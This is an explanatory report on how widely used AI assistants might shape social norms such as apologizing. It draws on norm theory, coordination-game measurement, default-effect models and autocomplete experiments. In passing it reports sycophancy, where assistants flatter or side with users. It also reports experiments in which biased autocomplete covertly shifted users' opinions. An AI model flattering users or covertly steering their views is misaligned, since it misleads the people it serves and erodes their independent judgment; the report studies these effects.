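# How widely used AI assistants could change human social norms

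## What a social norm is and how an assistant comes to have one

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, gives advice, writes and carries out tasks for its user. It is built on a language model, software that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage plausibly. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of its assistant, ChatGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. People ask assistants for facts and computer code, but also for things they might once have asked a friend, such as how to word a message to a landlord, whether a remark at dinner was rude, or whether to apologize after a quarrel. Developers train assistants to answer within the norms of the people who ask. But answers that reach so many people may also affect what those people expect of one another, and so could change the norms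 that developers wanted the assistant to respect.

Whether AI assistants could change social norms, and how anyone would notice, depends on what a social norm is. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) argues that much of the dispute over whether norms influence behavior arises because the word "norm" is used loosely. Her example is a society in which many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, but bribery is widespread. An observer there could not tell whether a person pays bribes just from knowing that she disapproves of them.

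### A rule that rests on expectations

Suppose two colleagues quarrel in a meeting, and their circle has a rule that people apologize the next day. On Bicchieri's definition, this rule is a social norm only if enough people know that it exists and applies to quarrels of this kind, and prefer to follow it on the condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough of the others do apologize. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the others think people should apologize, and may be ready to reward those who do or punish those who do not. Some people comply only if they expect sanctions, while for others it is enough that they consider the expectation legitimate.

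Bicchieri distinguishes conditional followers, who have this conditional preference, from the actual followers among them, who also hold the two beliefs and therefore want to comply. Suppose everyone in the office would apologize if the others did, but each believes that nobody does any more. Then everyone is a conditional follower and no one is an actual follower, so the norm exists but no one obeys it. The definition leaves open how many people are "enough", since the number varies between norms and between people.

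The preference has to be conditional because apologizing has a downside for the person who does it. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests conflict but everybody could gain, and she models these situations as games. The rankings below apply her model to the quarrel, using the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011).

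| Outcome, for one of the two colleagues | Rank without a norm | Rank with a norm and the right expectations |
|---|---|---|
| The other apologizes, I do not | Best | Third |
| We both apologize | Second | Best |
| Neither apologizes | Third | Second |
| I apologize, the other does not | Worst | Worst |

Without a norm, each person does better by not apologizing, whatever the other does, so neither apologizes, although both would prefer that both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The norm turns it into a game with two stable outcomes, one in which both apologize and one in which neither does. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. So the apology could disappear from the office just because people stopped expecting it, even if their characters and material interests stayed the same.

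Bicchieri thinks that people mostly follow norms automatically, when a situation resembles others they remember. Someone who mumbles "sorry" at the coffee machine doesn't reason through her definition first. Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction, a precise concept that yields testable predictions. The underlying beliefs and preferences are dispositions, which may become apparent only when something goes against them. A counterfactual question can test whether a person has them: would she keep apologizing if she learned that nobody else did, or that nobody expected it of her?

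### Approval and disapproval

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms without using conditional preferences. It calls behavior normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction is any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, however mild. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, and generic if it extends across much of a society, including people who have never met. Apologizing, for example, is a norm because people at large speak badly of those who refuse to do it, and they speak that way because others did before them. The sanction need not reach the offender, because people who hear gossip about a man who never apologized learn that they are expected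 to apologize.

The formal version, slightly simplified, runs as follows. An actor in situation *o* has a memory *m* that contains a record of somebody doing *a*. Add to that record that somebody else disapproved, and call the altered memory *m′*. The actor is sensitive to sanctions if

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m),

that is, if the record of disapproval makes the actor less likely to do *a*.

The two definitions mostly agree in familiar cases but differ on small groups. Bicchieri allows a norm to hold among a few people, whereas Leibo and colleagues would treat a couple's private way of making up as a tradition of that relationship rather than a norm. The definitions also differ when everyone expects an apology but nobody would ever remark on its absence. Bicchieri could still call this a norm, because her definition doesn't require sanctions, but it seems not to qualify under Leibo and colleagues'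 definition.

The difference matters most when the actor is a machine. One can test the inequality above on a language model by editing the text it receives, without deciding whether the model has beliefs or preferences. Bicchieri's conditions require an expectation and a preference, and it is disputable whether an assistant has either. Saying that an assistant "has" a norm is therefore best taken as shorthand for saying that its output regularly fits the norm. Bicchieri's definition is more useful for studying people, because it specifies what would have to change in them. The rival account draws attention to who voices approval, and an assistant voices approval when it tells a user she has nothing to apologize for.

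### Neighbors of a norm

Suppose a man apologizes after every quarrel. He may do it out of habit, as he brushes his teeth (Bicchieri's example), and would then keep doing it even among people who never apologized. He may have a favorable attitude toward apologies, where "attitude" means any feeling or opinion for or against something. Or he may hold a personal normative belief, which means he thinks people ought to apologize, whatever others think. He is following a social norm if he would stop on learning that the others had stopped and no longer expected him to apologize.

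The wording of the apology is largely a matter of convention. "Sorry" works because the hearer recognizes it, and a person who wants to apologize has no motive to use a word that nobody knows. Leibo and colleagues offer a test for this: if one could replace every memory a speaker has of people saying "hello" with some other phrase, the speaker should start greeting people with that phrase. Whether to apologize at all is different, because pride gives a person a motive not to. If a statute required the apology and a court could fine him for withholding it, he would be obeying a law, which is backed by formal sanctions. Leibo and colleagues count laws as a kind of explicit norm, but Bicchieri keeps them separate, and this report follows her usage. Baronchelli (2024) observes in *Shaping new norms for AI* that unwritten norms, from handshakes to notions of fairness, cover much more than regulations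 do.

Of the concepts related to social norms, a personal normative belief, or what someone personally thinks is right, is the easiest to confuse with a norm. In a study from the early 1970s that Bicchieri cites, all the landlords interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would, so they underestimated how common their own tolerance was. When people's own views differ from their beliefs about others, the beliefs about others often influence conduct more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Warner and DeFleur's 1969 study of discrimination, the main variable was what people believed society expected them to do, rather than what they personally thought was right. An assistant could therefore persuade many users that apologies are overrated without ending the norm of apologizing, as long as each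 user still believed that everyone else expects an apology. It could also weaken the norm by giving people the impression that others no longer bother to apologize, even if no one's own opinion of apologies changed.

The encyclopedia also describes an account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who hold that a group has a norm only if a significant proportion of its members themselves have the corresponding attitude, and a significant proportion know that they do. If almost everyone privately dislikes a rule but follows it because each thinks the others approve, the rule is a social norm on Bicchieri's account but not on this one.

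### How researchers measure norms

Behavior alone is poor evidence of a social norm. Someone who apologizes out of habit looks the same as someone who is following a norm, and when a norm forbids something, there is usually no behavior to observe. Researchers therefore ask people about their expectations, but people may answer with their own opinions or with whatever sounds respectable. In 2013, Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* introduced a method that gives respondents a financial reason to avoid such answers.

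Participants read about a situation and the actions open to someone in it, and rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". For the quarrel, the actions might range from never mentioning it again to apologizing in front of the whole team. At the end the experimenter picks one action at random and pays those whose rating matches the most common one. A participant who privately finds apologies silly has reason to set that view aside, because only a matching rating earns money. Any rating would earn the payment if everybody chose it, but a norm that all the participants know makes one rating stand out.

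Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people, paid them $7 for coming, and offered a further $5 or $10 for a match. The situations were versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and the other person with nothing, and the decider may give. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the decider may give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions. With the ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1, an $8–$2 split in the decider's favor scored −0.44 when the decider gave $2 and −0.67 when the decider took $3. A $6–$4 split scored 0.14 when the decider gave $4 and −0.09 when the decider took $1, so the same division went from just acceptable to just unacceptable.

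They then used the ratings to explain the choices of other people who played for real money. The model is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money that action *a* brings, V the value a person places on it, N(a) the action's rating, and γ how much the person cares about complying. Across several experiments people turned out to be willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

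The ratings seem fairly robust. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found similar ratings whether the rater was the decider, the recipient or a disinterested third party. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with four alternatives on 751 people in the United States and again found that taking was rated less acceptable than giving. But about half of the participants asked to match others' ratings misunderstood the task at first, and the gap between giving and taking was smaller than with the other methods. Participants who simply rated how socially appropriate each action was, without payment for a match, gave the ratings that best predicted actual choices. Huffman and colleagues caution that this may not hold for controversial norms, where unpaid raters have more reason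 to give the respectable answer.

Krupka and Weber acknowledge that their method measures what people jointly regard as appropriate, not what people regularly do, which further limits its use for studying norm change. Researchers have to ask about empirical expectations separately, and to test for a conditional preference they have to change people's expectations and see whether behavior changes too. In a 2015 experiment summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schram and Charness told players in dictator games what a group of uninvolved people thought the players ought to do, and the players' choices shifted. To show that an assistant had changed a norm, researchers would need this kind of evidence about expectations within a group and their effect on conduct. A survey finding that the assistant's users were less fond of apologies would not be enough.

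### Where an assistant's sense of the appropriate comes from

An assistant's advice about apologies comes first from the initial stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. That writing includes novels, advice columns and complaints about relatives who never say sorry, so it is full of sanctions in the sense used by Leibo and colleagues. On their account, a person can learn a norm just by hearing about the sanctions that others receive. The model also picks up a fair amount of common sense from this writing. Leibo and colleagues recall that safety researchers asked in 2016 how to specify to a cleaning robot that it may throw out a stray candy wrapper but not a stray cellphone. A language model already contains the information that the phone is more likely to belong to somebody.

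Text is nevertheless a lopsided record of what people want, because people usually state only their first choice. Suppose half of all writers think it best to apologize at once, second best to wait a day, and worst never to apologize, and the other half rank these in reverse. Their writing will then contain "at once" and "never" but not waiting a day, even though everyone prefers waiting a day to the other half's first choice. Leibo and colleagues use this kind of argument to explain how people who learn preferences through language can become polarized. They model human choice on the way a language model completes a pattern, so the argument presumably applies to language models too.

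A system with only this first training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore have people compare or grade its replies, then adjust the model to make the kind those people prefer more likely. Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* dates the publication of OpenAI's research on tuning a language model with human preferences to 2019, and of its research on InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT that follows instructions better than earlier models, to January 2022. Like a sanction, a rating expresses approval and changes later behavior. But the developer selects and instructs a small group of raters, whereas people throughout a society apply the sanctions that sustain a human norm. Raters may also like replies that take their side, which is one plausible source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user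 more than the case warrants.

Written instructions add to this. Some come from the developer, including published documents on how the assistant should behave. Others come from a business that builds the assistant into its service. An airline, for example, might instruct it to apologize for every delay, whoever was at fault. Users can add their own instructions too. In July 2023, OpenAI introduced custom instructions, which let ChatGPT users set standing preferences for its replies. Some assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations. Two people who describe the same quarrel with a colleague in the same words may then get different advice, because one of them spent the previous month complaining about the colleague and the assistant's notes on that colleague contain only the complaints.

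## The difference between following a norm and shaping it

People pass norms to an assistant through their writing, ratings and instructions, and the assistant may also influence people's norms. Norm-shaping means that a social norm differs from its counterfactual, which is the norm people would have now if the assistant didn't exist but the world were otherwise alike.

### One town, with and without assistants

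Suppose that in 2020 nine in ten residents of a town expected an apology after a quarrel, and that by 2030 only six in ten do. Assistants became popular in between, but generational change could also explain the decline. Perhaps older residents cared most about apologies, and as they died, a generation that cared less took their place. Leibo and colleagues count this among the ordinary causes of norm change. If the figure would have fallen to six in ten without assistants, then assistants did not shape the norm, even if they had been telling people for years to skip the apology. Their advice was norm-tracking, meaning that it followed a decline already under way.

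The definition also covers a case that a before-and-after comparison would miss. Suppose nine in ten people still expect an apology in 2030, but only six in ten would have done so if assistants had not kept recommending it. Then the assistants shaped the norm by preserving it. If assistants instead cause a norm to decline ten years earlier than it otherwise would have, they shape it during those ten years and perhaps not afterwards, so a claim that assistants shaped a norm needs a date. The definition applies whether or not anyone intended the difference, and whether or not it is for the worse.

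*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) offers a way to make the comparison precise. It simulates users who each have a personal assistant, and user *i*'s values V change from one step to the next by the rule

Vᵢ(t+1) = Vᵢ(t) + ΔV_intrinsic + ΔV_social + ΔV_AI + ΔV_learning.

The social term pulls a user toward the average values of her nearest neighbors in a network, and the learning term adjusts her values to the feedback she gets from the wider social environment. The assistant's term, in its general form, is

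ΔV_AI = Φ · (Mᵢ(t) − Vᵢ(t)),

where Mᵢ is the assistant's model of what the user values and Φ is the strength of the pull, which can vary with how much she uses the assistant and how susceptible she is.

To measure the assistants' effect, one would simulate the same population twice, the second time with the assistant's term set to zero, and compare the results. Adding up the assistant terms within a single run would give the wrong answer, because a user influenced by her assistant also influences her neighbors. That part of the effect is counted as social influence, and it can reach people who have never used an assistant. However, the rule describes only what people value, and a norm also depends on what they expect of one another.

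Researchers cannot observe the same town both with and without assistants, so they would do better to compare whole offices or villages. If they gave assistants to a random half of a town's residents, the two halves would still quarrel and make up with each other, so any change in the norm would reach both. The researchers would also have to decide what "without the assistant" means. A person who has no assistant asks a friend or reads an advice column, and if the friend would have given the same advice, the assistant made no difference. A narrower test would compare an assistant that recommends apologies with one that does not. This separates the effect of the default from the effect of having an assistant at all, and a developer can more easily act on the result.

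Persuading one person isn't enough to shape a norm. A conditional follower who has lost faith in apologies will probably keep making them as long as he thinks his colleagues apologize and expect him to.

### Radio, etiquette books and social feeds

Media influenced social norms before AI assistants existed. Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, cites a radio program about reconciliation in Rwanda that changed how people perceived social norms and influenced how they cooperated. Someone who listens to a popular program can assume that her neighbors are listening too. Gonzalez-Torres (2022), in *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms*, suggests that local media may affect norms especially strongly because they make locally relevant information common knowledge in a community, which means that everyone has it, everyone knows that everyone has it, and so on.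 The paper examines this possibility in the setting of the Ebola outbreak.

An etiquette writer reaches fewer people than a widely used AI assistant, but she publishes her rules under her own name. A reader can show the page to a cousin who refuses to apologize, and the cousin can answer that people no longer follow that book. Users of an assistant can hardly argue this way because they have no shared text; each has seen only their own conversations, in wording that may never recur.

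Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, are closer to assistants in scale and personalization. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes them as shaping the information people encounter, whereas language models increasingly take part in the writing itself. A feed mostly selects from what other people have made, so it gives its user an impression, accurate or not, of what those people think. An assistant composes its answer, and may also write the user's apology to a colleague. The colleague sees only a polite message and may take it as evidence of how people in the office behave.

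### The argument in five premises

The argument that widely used assistants shape social norms has five premises.

1. Assistants lean in particular directions on questions of conduct, and users accept the lean.
2. Contact with assistants changes users durably, including how they deal with other people.
3. The lean is shared across users, so the changes add up instead of canceling out.
4. When enough individuals have changed, people's expectations of one another change as well.
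5. The changed norm returns to the models, through the text and feedback that developers use to train them.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough for AI assistants to shape norms. If premise 5 also holds, norms could keep shifting, because each generation of models would start from norms that the previous generation had altered.

Premise 1 needs evidence that the assistant has a lean and that its users move toward it. An assistant has a lean if its usual answer differs from the one the user's own community would give, and researchers could measure this gap with the coordination games of Krupka and Weber. For example, an assistant that calls an apology unnecessary has no lean in a town where everybody agrees. Users may ignore a lean, so a randomized comparison also needs to show that people who consult the assistant end up closer to its answer than people who don't.

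Testing premise 2 requires measuring how users treat other people after the conversation is over, preferably weeks later. A user who is curt with a chatbot may still be civil to her sister. Yasseri and colleagues argue that a habit that persists after an encounter with a machine shows an effect beyond that encounter, but that a stable social norm also requires shared expectations and reinforcement across many interactions.

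Researchers could test premise 3 by comparing how much advice varies among people who ask assistants with how much it varies among similar people who ask their friends. Personalization complicates the comparison. In the rule from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each assistant pulls its user toward its own model of that user, so a perfectly accurate model exerts no pull. Such assistants would push a population in one direction only if their models of many users were wrong in the same way, for instance by representing them all as slightly more conciliatory than they are.

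*Technohybridism* (2026) gives an example of what to look for under premise 4, which concerns expectations. Suppose teachers adopt a model's phrasings for their feedback and then write them into their grading rubrics. Students whose writing departs from those phrasings may now lose marks. Teachers and students come to expect these phrasings from each other, so what was only common usage has become a norm. To document this, researchers would have to follow the same groups over time, as Yasseri and colleagues recommend. People who never use an assistant would be especially informative. If the norm itself has changed, their conduct should shift too, because the people around them expect different things.

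Evidence for premise 5 would have to show that a changed norm entered the training material and made the next model's leaning stronger or changed its direction. Leibo and colleagues expect that foundation models, the large models on which assistants run, will soon have helped produce most data on the internet. They worry that the norms models learn from such data could diverge from human values. But a model could learn from another model's text without any person's norms having changed in between, and premise 5 requires the loop to pass through human norms.

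The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. Premise 2 may be dispensable while people keep using assistants. If everyone in an office lets an assistant write their messages, and it always adds an apology, people will come to expect apologies even though no one's own habits have changed. But this norm would be more fragile, and might collapse if the assistants stopped adding apologies. Premise 4 is harder to do without, though it is easy to overlook. Leibo and colleagues write that models' value judgments about people will influence a culture's understanding of appropriate behavior if enough people read them. But even a large number of readers may not be enough if each of them reads alone.

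### The same advice, received in private

Imagine a town in which people apologize the day after a quarrel and everybody uses the same assistant. The developer then changes the assistant's default so that it tells anyone who asks about a quarrel that adults can disagree without apologizing afterwards. Every resident eventually asks and is convinced. But they all ask in private, and each assumes that she alone received this advice and that the others still believe in apologizing.

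By summer, everyone in the town has reversed their personal normative beliefs. But the two expectations that support the norm have not changed. Each resident still thinks that the others apologize and that they think she should. Those who care about these expectations keep apologizing. A pollster who asked whether apologies are necessary would hear "no" from everyone. A researcher who paid residents to match one another's ratings would still find apologizing rated "very socially appropriate", because each resident would base her guess on the opinions her neighbors used to hold.

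Suppose the local newspaper then reports that the whole town has been getting the same advice and agreeing with it. Each resident learns that the others do not think she should apologize, and that they now know she thinks the same about them, though she learns nothing new about apologies themselves. She no longer expects them to disapprove if she does not apologize, and she no longer expects them to apologize to her, so the apologies stop. If a town had no such norm and the advice favored apologies, publicizing the residents' agreement could help start one.

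The newspaper's effect depends on its being public as well as on what it reports. Suppose a friend had instead told each resident, in confidence, that everyone else had changed their minds. Each resident would stop believing that the others wanted an apology, but she might still expect them to apologize, because as far as she knew they hadn't heard the secret. People would begin to skip apologies one by one, and each would be surprised that the others were doing the same.

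Even without a newspaper or an indiscreet friend, the calm of the first summer might not last. A few residents may care little about what others expect and would act on their new opinion at once. Leibo and colleagues describe how norms can change quickly when many people dislike the status quo but keep quiet because dissent seems risky. Once something shows them that the risk is falling, some break with the norm, which makes it safer for others to follow. The assistant would have created many such people by persuading everyone in private.

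The thought experiment also assumes that a person can change her own mind without revising her picture of what other people think. Lin's model suggests that she would revise it somewhat. In the model, everyone is uncertain how appropriate an action is, so each person combines a shared starting estimate with her own private impression and uses the result to infer what others think. We can apply the model to the town by treating the advice as the average impression of eight outsiders and assuming that the shared starting estimate is exactly as reliable as one person's impression. Lin's formulas then give these effects of moving the advice by one point on a scale of appropriateness.

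| | Change in a resident's own view | Change in her belief about the others' average view |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks she alone received the advice | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Everyone knows that everyone received it | 0.80 | 0.88 |

When the advice is private, her belief about the others moves by 0.40, because she has learned something about the situation from the advice and assumes that the others have learned part of it from their own impressions. But the others have moved by 0.80, so she underestimates the change by half. When the advice is public, she takes into account that they have heard it and also revises her guess about what they thought beforehand, which is why the last figure is slightly higher than 0.80. In the simplest version of Lin's model of conduct, people's actions shift by exactly as much as their beliefs about others' views, so behavior in the town would change less than half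 as much with private advice as with public advice.

These figures depend on the chosen reliabilities, and Lin's result concerns ideal reasoners who share a single fixed standard of appropriateness. Real norms may have no standard other than people's expectations. Lin also cites experiments that delivered the same message privately and publicly, including one that used a radio program about violence against women, and says the effects of publicity on behavior may be large but depend on context. Private advice therefore seems to weaken the link between changes in individuals and changes in a norm, but not to remove it.

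### What a chatbot reveals about other people

In a discussion of political polarization, Leibo and colleagues raise an objection that also applies to premise 4. A social media feed that favors one side suggests to its user that her friends, or people like her, support that side. A conversation with a chatbot gives users "no information on what their friends think". They may also see the chatbot as the representative of a company, and people are unlikely to pick up political attitudes from someone so unlike themselves. If this holds for norms in general, assistants may change their users' opinions but mostly leave their expectations unchanged, much as in the town's first summer.

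One reply is that a user may take the assistant's answer as a report of common opinion. Leibo and colleagues themselves observe that some people treat AI systems as an authority on objective facts, even while believing that the systems speak for a company. Whether people in a given country expect an apology after a quarrel is a question of fact, so users could trust the assistant on that too. A user who knows that the model learned from a vast amount of human writing also has some reason to treat its answer as a rough summary of what people think. An answer such as "most people wouldn't expect an apology for that" directly describes a normative expectation. In Lin's model, changing a report of what people believe others approve of shifts the recipient's idea of the norm more than an equal change in a report of what they personally approve of. With the values used above, the shift is twice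 as large.

This reply shows that the objection is too sweeping, but the reply works better for some norms than for others. A woman who has shared an office with four colleagues for ten years knows what they expect, and a chatbot's summary of what people generally expect is unlikely to change her mind about them. She has much less to go on in her first week at a new firm, or in a foreign country. So does a child who asks a chatbot something too embarrassing to ask a person, an example from Leibo and colleagues. The people who depend most on an assistant to learn what a norm is are therefore those who don't yet know it well.

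Another reply is that an assistant can influence norms by what it doesn't say. Someone might send extremist jokes to a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend, just to see what happens. Leibo and colleagues suggest that if the chatbot doesn't object, it may inadvertently teach the user that such jokes are tolerated, and if it answers with similar jokes, the user may conclude that they are normal in their community. The researchers cite the journalist Max Fisher's account of a man who traded racist memes with a friend as a provocation, came to mean them within six months, and was later accused of a violent attack. They argue that the friend didn't need to be human for this to happen. But their argument rests on one anecdote about a human friend, so it shows little more than that a chatbot could conceivably have the same effect.

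An assistant's silence is evidence about other people only if the user assumes that it would object to the things people object to. The idea that a chatbot represents a company supported the earlier objection, but it also partly weakens it. People expect companies to be more cautious than their friends, so a user may reason that if a company's chatbot doesn't object to a joke, hardly anyone will. But if he thinks the company built the chatbot to let everything pass so that he stays a customer, he can't infer anything about other people from its silence.

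The objection is also weaker where people can observe each other's conduct, regardless of how they see their assistants. A chatbot may reveal nothing about a person's colleagues, but if several of them stop apologizing because of advice they received in private, the rest of the office will notice and begin to change their empirical expectations, even without a feed. This cannot happen where conduct is hidden. Few people know whether the couple next door apologize to each other, so a norm about that could remain in place long after most couples had privately given it up.

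## Defaults in wording, judgement and action

Suppose a man asks an assistant to write to a colleague he argued with that morning. He explains what the argument was about but doesn't mention tone, and the draft begins "I'm sorry about earlier." That sentence is a default, something an assistant says or does when the user hasn't asked for anything different. He could delete it, but if he sends the draft unchanged, he will have apologized without deciding to.

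Defaults are a good place to test the first premise, that assistants lean in particular directions and users accept the lean, because a default takes effect unless somebody objects. A man whose assistant drafts a message that begins with an apology may not mind the apology enough to make the effort of removing it. He may also read the draft as an implied recommendation and think that perhaps such messages usually begin that way. Or he may not notice that he had a choice, since the draft doesn't show him the other drafts he might have received.

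These reasons affect norms differently. A man who keeps the apology to save effort keeps his earlier views of apologies and of his colleagues. If he reads it as a recommendation, he has changed his idea of what others expect. If he never notices the choice, his own beliefs may stay the same, but the message may still affect what his colleague expects.

### The effort of asking for something else

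*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) formally models the role of effort. Each user wants a particular result, represented by a number θ, such as how contrite the message to the colleague should sound. Preferences across the population follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Training gives the assistant an accurate picture of this curve but no information about where a given user falls on it.

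The user can supply that information through prompts, follow-up requests and edits. The model combines all of these into one signal *s*, which is right on average but imprecise, and lets her choose how precise to be. The assistant then produces

output = w·s + (1 − w)·μ, with w = σ² / (σ² + σ_U²),

where σ_U² is the variance of the error in her signal. If she gives no indication of what she wants, w is 0 and the output is μ, the default. She picks the precision that minimizes

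E[(output − θ)²] + λ·I, with I = −½ ln(1 − w).

The first term is the expected mismatch between what she gets and what she wants. I is the amount of information she conveys, and λ is the effort each unit takes. Describing her preference perfectly would take an infinite amount of information. She can instead do the task herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort, Γ, and gives her exactly what she wants.

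Castro and colleagues prove that two thresholds divide users by how far their preferences lie from the average. Users below the first threshold accept the default, those between the two give instructions, and those beyond the second do the work themselves. The table below applies their formulas to a population whose preferences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with λ and Γ both set to 1.

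| How far her preference is from the average | What she does | How far the result is from the average, typically |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 |
| 0.8 | Accepts the default | 0 |
| 1.0 | Gives instructions | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | Gives instructions | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | Writes it herself | 2.0 |

With these values, users whose preferences are within about 0.87 standard deviations of the default accept it (about 61 percent), those between 0.87 and 1.45 give instructions (24 percent), and those further away do without the assistant (15 percent). Users with slight preferences lose most. A user at 0.8 would have liked something different, but not enough to ask for it, so she ends up further from what she wanted than a user at 1.0, who did ask.

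An accurate default draws people in from both sides equally, so the average message stays as contrite as before and only the variety shrinks. If the mean assumed by the assistant differs from the real one, the assumed mean replaces μ in the formula, with weight 1 − w, and the average shifts towards it. No finite effort brings this weight to zero. Castro and colleagues therefore find that any directional bias influences what users produce, even though the users in the model know about the bias and try to correct for it.

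A default can also be a lean without being biased in the usual sense, because it can be accurate for a whole country but not for one town. Suppose people in the town typically want messages 0.8 standard deviations more contrite than the national average. A typical resident then accepts the national default, and those who do give instructions get messages somewhere between their own preference and the default. As a result, the town's messages become less contrite.

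Castro and colleagues measure homogenization by variance, which may understate how much a default changes everyday life. Suppose giving instructions is so laborious that nobody does it. With Γ still at 1, everyone within one standard deviation of the average accepts the default, so 68 percent of people send identical messages. But the variance falls only from 1 to about 0.8, because the people who still write their own messages are those furthest from the average. Someone trying to learn what is normal in her office would probably pay more attention to the 68 percent than to the variance.

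Castro and colleagues assume in their model that users know exactly what they want and can predict what the assistant will produce. They chose these assumptions to show that output becomes more uniform even when nobody makes a mistake. They expect the effect to be strongest where speed matters or where people would struggle to do the task unaided, and weaker where developers make it easier to state preferences, for example through custom instructions.

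However, preferences in this model never change. Users send messages they would not have written, but their views on apologies stay the same. The model therefore covers the effect on behavior and on people who observe it, but not on users' own opinions. It also explains little about newcomers who don't yet know how contrite to be and so have no settled preference that the default could differ from.

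### What OpenAI has written down

Developers choose some defaults deliberately and publish them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised. It also gives each rule's level, which determines who may override the rule. A user-level rule holds until the user asks for something else, so it is a default in the sense used here.

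Under the user-level rules in that version, the assistant was to assume an objective point of view on contested matters and also present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. It was also not to lie or be sycophantic. The weaker guidelines allowed any topic outside a set of fixed restrictions, and under them the assistant was to state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

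An objective point of view is a workable default for a question such as whether the death penalty is justified, because an answer can set out the arguments on each side. It gives less guidance when a man wants a message written to his colleague, because the draft must either include an apology or leave it out, and neither choice is neutral. The assistant could ask him which he prefers, as the guideline on clarifying questions would allow. But answering each question takes some of the effort he was trying to save, so an assistant that people like using will probably make most small choices without asking, and everyday manners consist largely of such choices.

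A written rule also shows only what a developer intends. In a 2023 study cited by Castro and colleagues, Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests and found left-leaning answers in 14 of them. The study tested an early version of ChatGPT, and such tests place answers on their own scale rather than comparing them with the views of a particular user's neighbors. The study is evidence that a model can have a consistent tendency, but it does not show that a model leans one way on questions of conduct.

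### Suggestions in mid-sentence

The evidence is better on whether users go along with a lean once it exists. In March 2026, *Science Advances* published two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a sentence as someone types. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the forerunner, a study in which Jakesch had people write about social media with a biased assistant. The new experiments also tested why opinions shift and whether warnings help.

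In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes three groups. One group wrote unaided. Another could press the tab key to insert suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to favor standardized tests. The third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that mixed questions on testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

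People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than reading a list of arguments before writing, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift. The timing differed too, since people using autocomplete met the arguments in the middle of a sentence.

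The second experiment measured how each person's opinions changed. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and, some weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from the more advanced GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the program suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who saw suggestions moved toward the model's position, while those who wrote without them did not.

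Few participants noticed. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most people rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither made the shift smaller. So although people may keep a default because they don't see a choice, that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, saying that "nothing helped". The team had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have had some success against misinformation. A general warning doesn't show a writer what she would have written without the suggestions, and Williams-Ceci wonders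 whether an intervention would have to appear beside each one.

Saving effort cannot be the whole explanation either. In the first experiment, roughly 30 percent of the participants with autocomplete accepted no suggested words, and the shift appeared among them too. These participants chose not to use the suggestions, so comparing them with the unaided writers is less reliable than comparing the full groups. Still, the result suggests that deleting an unwanted sentence may not undo the effect of having read it.

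The experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. She and her colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the shift could have faded within days.

For premise 1, these results support the claim that users can move toward an assistant's bias, at least briefly, without noticing it or agreeing with it. They do not show that commonly used assistants have such biases, because the researchers introduced the bias themselves. The topics were also public policy issues, whereas norms such as apologizing concern how people treat each other.

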